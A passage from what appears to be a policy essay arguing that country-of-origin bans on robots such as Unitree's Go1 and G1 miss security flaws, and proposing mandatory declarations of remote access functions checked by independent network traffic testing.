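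A robot's country of origin is also a poor guide to ordinary flaws. An American company can leave its robots' Bluetooth connections open to attack or send their readings to a server without telling the owner. Its robots would not be on the Covered List, and the listing doesn't require anyone to test them. Buyers may become less careful if they assume a robot made in the United States has passed a security inspection.

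The robots that prompted the concern are still in use. A university can learn from an inspection of the Go1 that it should disconnect the robot or remove the access service, but a ban on future models gives it no information about the robots it already has.

Europe's machinery rules allow more inspection, but they wouldn't reliably catch the same problems. An authority can demand source code only to check health and safety requirements. It could probably investigate a remote access service that lets a stranger move a robot's arms, but it would have a weaker case for investigating a robot that quietly sends its battery readings abroad without endangering anyone. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products, but its main duties don't apply until December 2027. Unitree's humanoid went on sale in Europe on 22 July 2026, according to Wireless Estimator, six days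 before the FCC's listing.

A government could combine the two approaches by excluding companies that a hostile state can command and requiring every other manufacturer to declare all remote access functions and every server its robots contact. An independent laboratory could then run each model on a monitored network and compare its traffic with the declaration. This test wouldn't find a function that stays dormant while it runs, but it would probably have caught the Go1's connection to its cloud service and the G1's regular reports. Repeating it after major updates would cost far less than replacing a fleet of robots.

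As a first step, the Department of War could publish the tests that each conditionally approved robot passed, the remote functions the department found and the conditions it set for updates. It could withhold details that would help an attacker. Buyers could then ask American manufacturers to submit their robots to the same tests.
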